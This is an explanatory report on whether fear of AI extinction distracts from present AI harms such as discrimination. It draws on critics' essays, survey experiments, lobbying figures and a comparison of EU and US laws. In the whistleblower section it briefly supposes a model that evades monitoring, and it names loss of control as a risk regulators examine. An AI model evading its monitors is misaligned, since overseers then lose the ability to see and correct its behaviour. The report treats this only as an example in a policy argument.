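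| Outside testing | Normally required under the Code | Not required; companies must describe how they use outsiders | No outside audits | Voluntary government access | Federal review before deployment |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None | Not among the main provisions | Licenses can block foreign access | Ban, pause and supervised destruction |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Fines below the original bill's $10 million and $30 million | None for declining to give early access | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for companies |

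## Does concern about extinction draw attention from present harms?

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about discrimination, misinformation or the other harms AI already causes. It is harder to tell whether fear of extinction distracts lawmakers from those harms. The EU postponed its rules on hiring software while it began enforcing its rules on the most capable models, but late technical standards and complaints about cost explain the delay better than fear of extinction does.

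### The charge of distraction

This criticism predates ChatGPT. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), Crawford and Calo argued that fears about the future were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". One of their examples was software that judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate for white defendants.

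The best-known version of this argument came in March 2023, in response to the open letter that called for a six-month pause on some AI development. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023): "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They wanted people to look at the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also proposed making companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

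That June, in an editorial excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editors of *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They argued that such talk also lets executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Critics have made this charge more pointedly since Jacob Coxon's resignation. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are implying that their own work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds that if AI is an unprecedented threat that only specialists understand, decisions about energy use and working conditions start to look like engineering problems, and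 the public loses its say in them.

A warning can help a company's sales and still be sincere, or even true. A vaccine maker stands to profit from warning of a pandemic, but the pandemic may still come. The sales-pitch argument is therefore a reason to check the warnings, not to dismiss them. *Nature*'s prediction about regulation looks doubtful, because California and New York have since passed laws specifically about catastrophic risk. Its prediction about a race has held up better. Of the 21 members of Congress who appear to take human-level AI seriously, seven focus mainly on beating China to it.

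### Philanthropic money in Washington

Some critics think donors put extinction on Washington's agenda. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms", according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023).

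The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places many such fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from another Moskovitz charity in 2023. A government watchdog quoted in the article calls the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

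At least two of the senators with fellows have since acted as the charge would predict. Mike Rounds has warned about AI-made pandemics, and Blumenthal has proposed mandatory testing of the most capable models. But a senator who already worried about these dangers would be more likely to want a fellow who understood them. A fair test would compare offices that asked for a fellow and got one with offices that asked and didn't, and nobody seems to have made that comparison.

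The donors also faced powerful competition from technology companies. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, almost six times what Moskovitz's charity gave Horizon the next year. The comparison is rough because the companies also lobbied on taxes, antitrust and many other issues besides AI.

David Sacks thinks the same donors' money has turned Americans against AI and encouraged too much regulation, whereas the critics in Politico's article expected it to protect technology companies from regulation. In support, he cited an estimate that a few donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, and a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a reply from Matthew Adelstein, a student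 who writes about the movement these donors support, who says that most people's fears about AI are "not the ones the billionaires talk about" but cheating, bias and lost jobs.

Polls support Adelstein, so if the donors wanted extinction to be the public's main worry about AI, they have failed. They may have had more influence on what congressional staff discuss, but Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk.

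A newer worry, raised by the technology news site TNW, is that independent scrutiny of AI companies could come to depend on how much those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion this year across all its causes, and it is a favorite of Anthropic executives, who may soon have far more to donate, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Last year it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyze the July breach. A researcher whose salary ultimately comes from Anthropic shares may find it awkward to recommend that Anthropic stop. Even if the donors never interfere, this supports, to some extent, *Nature*'s complaint about who dominates the debate.

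### The opposite complaint

People who fear catastrophe complain in turn that laws written for present harms don't address the larger danger. Their best example is the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which would have done almost nothing about a chatbot that gave good advice on making a nerve agent.

The argument that concern about extinction distracts from present harms can influence lawmakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears about human existence distract them from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords inquiry also accepted that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out and that there are no early-warning indicators for them. Someone who fears catastrophe would say that lawmakers need to prepare early for a danger without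 warning signs.

This complaint is easier to support than the charge of distraction, because anyone can read a law and see what it omits. But the fact that rules on hiring software don't cover pathogens doesn't show that working on those rules stopped lawmakers from dealing with pathogens. In Europe, they ended up doing both.

### What happens when people read about extinction

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the best test of whether concern about extinction distracts the public from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select only the favorable results afterward.

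Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All three took place between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

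Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, the figures for those harms should be negative.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
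| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (1–5 scale) | – | +0.25 (1–5 scale); +0.31 (1–10 scale) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18 (1–5 scale) | – | +0.12 (1–5 scale); +0.14 (1–10 scale) |
| Likelihood of present harms | – | +0.36 (1–10 scale) | +0.07 (1–10 scale) |
| Impact of present harms if they happen | – | −0.42 (1–10 scale) | +0.11 (1–10 scale) |

Six of the seven figures for present harms are positive. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would seem to succeed by luck, and after they corrected for this, most of the six were too small to distinguish from chance. The only clear effects left in the table are that the headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm in Studies 1 and 3, and more capable of present harms in Study 1.

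The exception, −0.42, deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. After the correction, it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (an adjusted P-value of 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). It also best fits the claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms, since biased software could easily seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction.

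But the drop didn't recur in the larger Study 3. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any true drop was probably no more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. The results may have differed because Study 2 included Britons, or because each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen present harm instead of the whole list.

These experiments can't show what years of headlines do. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting and could rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and readers have limited time. Someone who reads every story about rogue AI may never open the one about biased software, yet still call bias a serious problem in a survey. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claims only that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. A review,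 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

No other team seems to have repeated the experiments. In the closest work, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public action. If warnings about extinction attract little attention, they probably don't draw much away from other issues.

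### Worries that go together

People who worry about one danger from AI also tend to worry about the others. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research on reasoning and behavior, asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI, including job losses, discrimination and superintelligence. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that all 120 pairs of concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single underlying factor, something like general worry about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in answers.

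That is the opposite of what we would expect if worrying more about extinction made people worry less about discrimination. However, some people rate everything on a list highly, and this habit alone would produce positive correlations. Hoes and Gilardi also found that existential and present risks formed two separate factors in their data. Separate factors can still be correlated, just as math and reading are different skills but children who are good at one are often good at the other.

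In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that superintelligence ranked 13th of 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three, and discrimination was tenth. Many of the middle concerns were too close together to rank reliably, but superintelligence clearly wasn't drawing attention from the top three.

Polls over time show the same pattern. Concern that AI will end humanity rose between late 2024 and spring 2026, and more people expected job losses over roughly the same period. Improvements in AI could have caused both increases, so the polls don't prove that one worry has no effect on the other.

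### What lawmakers passed, delayed and dropped

Surveys of the public can't show what happens in a legislature, where time really is limited. The laws themselves are better evidence.

| | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | EU bans on practices such as social scoring, and on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent; the US Take It Down Act of 2025, against publishing such images | EU duties for models with systemic risk; SB 53 in California; the RAISE Act in New York |
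| Delayed | EU rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software | None of these laws |
| Weakened or dropped | A separate EU law on liability for AI; discrimination as a risk that every signatory of the Code must examine | Outside audits and larger fines in the RAISE Act |
| Proposed in Congress but not passed | – | The superintelligence ban; mandatory testing before sale |

Lawmakers have passed and weakened rules on both present harms and catastrophic risks, so the overall record doesn't suggest that one set of rules is advancing at the other's expense. The most obvious exception is the European delay, which applied to the rules for hiring software but not to those for the most capable models.

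The delay is not evidence of crowding out, because even if nobody had feared extinction, companies would have complained about the cost of the hiring rules and the technical standards would have been late. Colorado's experience suggests the same. The state had no law on catastrophic AI risk, but it still postponed its 2024 law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring when businesses objected in 2025.

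Complaints about cost don't fully explain why the hiring rules were delayed, since technology executives also asked for a delay to the rules for general-purpose models and didn't get one. But the heaviest duties in the rules for models affect only a few companies, which already had a Code of Practice to follow. Fear of catastrophe may have helped keep those rules on schedule, but that doesn't mean it caused the delay to the hiring rules. The regulation that postponed the hiring rules also added the ban on AI-made sexual images, which suggests that lawmakers hadn't lost interest in present harms.

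The Code of Practice is better evidence for the critics, because its drafters kept loss of control on the list of risks that every company must examine but took large-scale discrimination off it. One defense of this choice is that simpler software discriminates too. That defense holds only if the Act's other rules deal with discrimination, and the main ones don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a rejected job applicant has to rely on older equality and data protection laws.

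### Rules that serve both

Some measures help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, reaches a similar position by objecting to private companies' power over the future, whether or not AI would kill everyone.

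Incident reporting is a good example. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. The disclosures covered fewer than half of the incidents involving discrimination or privacy, and almost none of those involving wider social harms such as disinformation. Companies seem to mention a harm mainly when somebody can make them pay for it, so a regulator who relies on what they volunteer will miss many harms. The European Code's reporting duty includes serious breaches of fundamental rights law, but California's covers only incidents related to catastrophe, so a company wouldn't have to report a model that discriminated against thousands of people.

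Whistleblower protection could also cover both present harms and catastrophic risks with little extra effort. An engineer who finds that a model rejects women's job applications needs much the same protection as one who finds that it evades monitoring. SB 53 gives its special protection only to employees who work on catastrophic risks, while people can use the AI Office's confidential tool to report other violations too.

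Outside audits are harder to share between the two concerns. One audit law can give evaluators access to a model, secure computers and a right to publish, which are as useful for finding bias as for finding dangerous abilities. But someone who can judge whether a chatbot's advice would help make a pathogen probably can't judge whether a hiring tool is fair to older applicants.

### Where the two compete

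Regulators have to choose how to use their staff. The AI Office could soon have to divide its staff's time between checking the most capable models and handling cases about chatbots and deepfakes. More money would ease the problem, but not quickly. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

Political deals can set the two concerns against each other more directly. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would give up state laws on AI development in exchange for audits of leading companies. Depending on how courts read "development", a state could lose protections against unfair software. That trade might be acceptable to a lawmaker who cared only about catastrophe, but probably not to one who cared only about discrimination.
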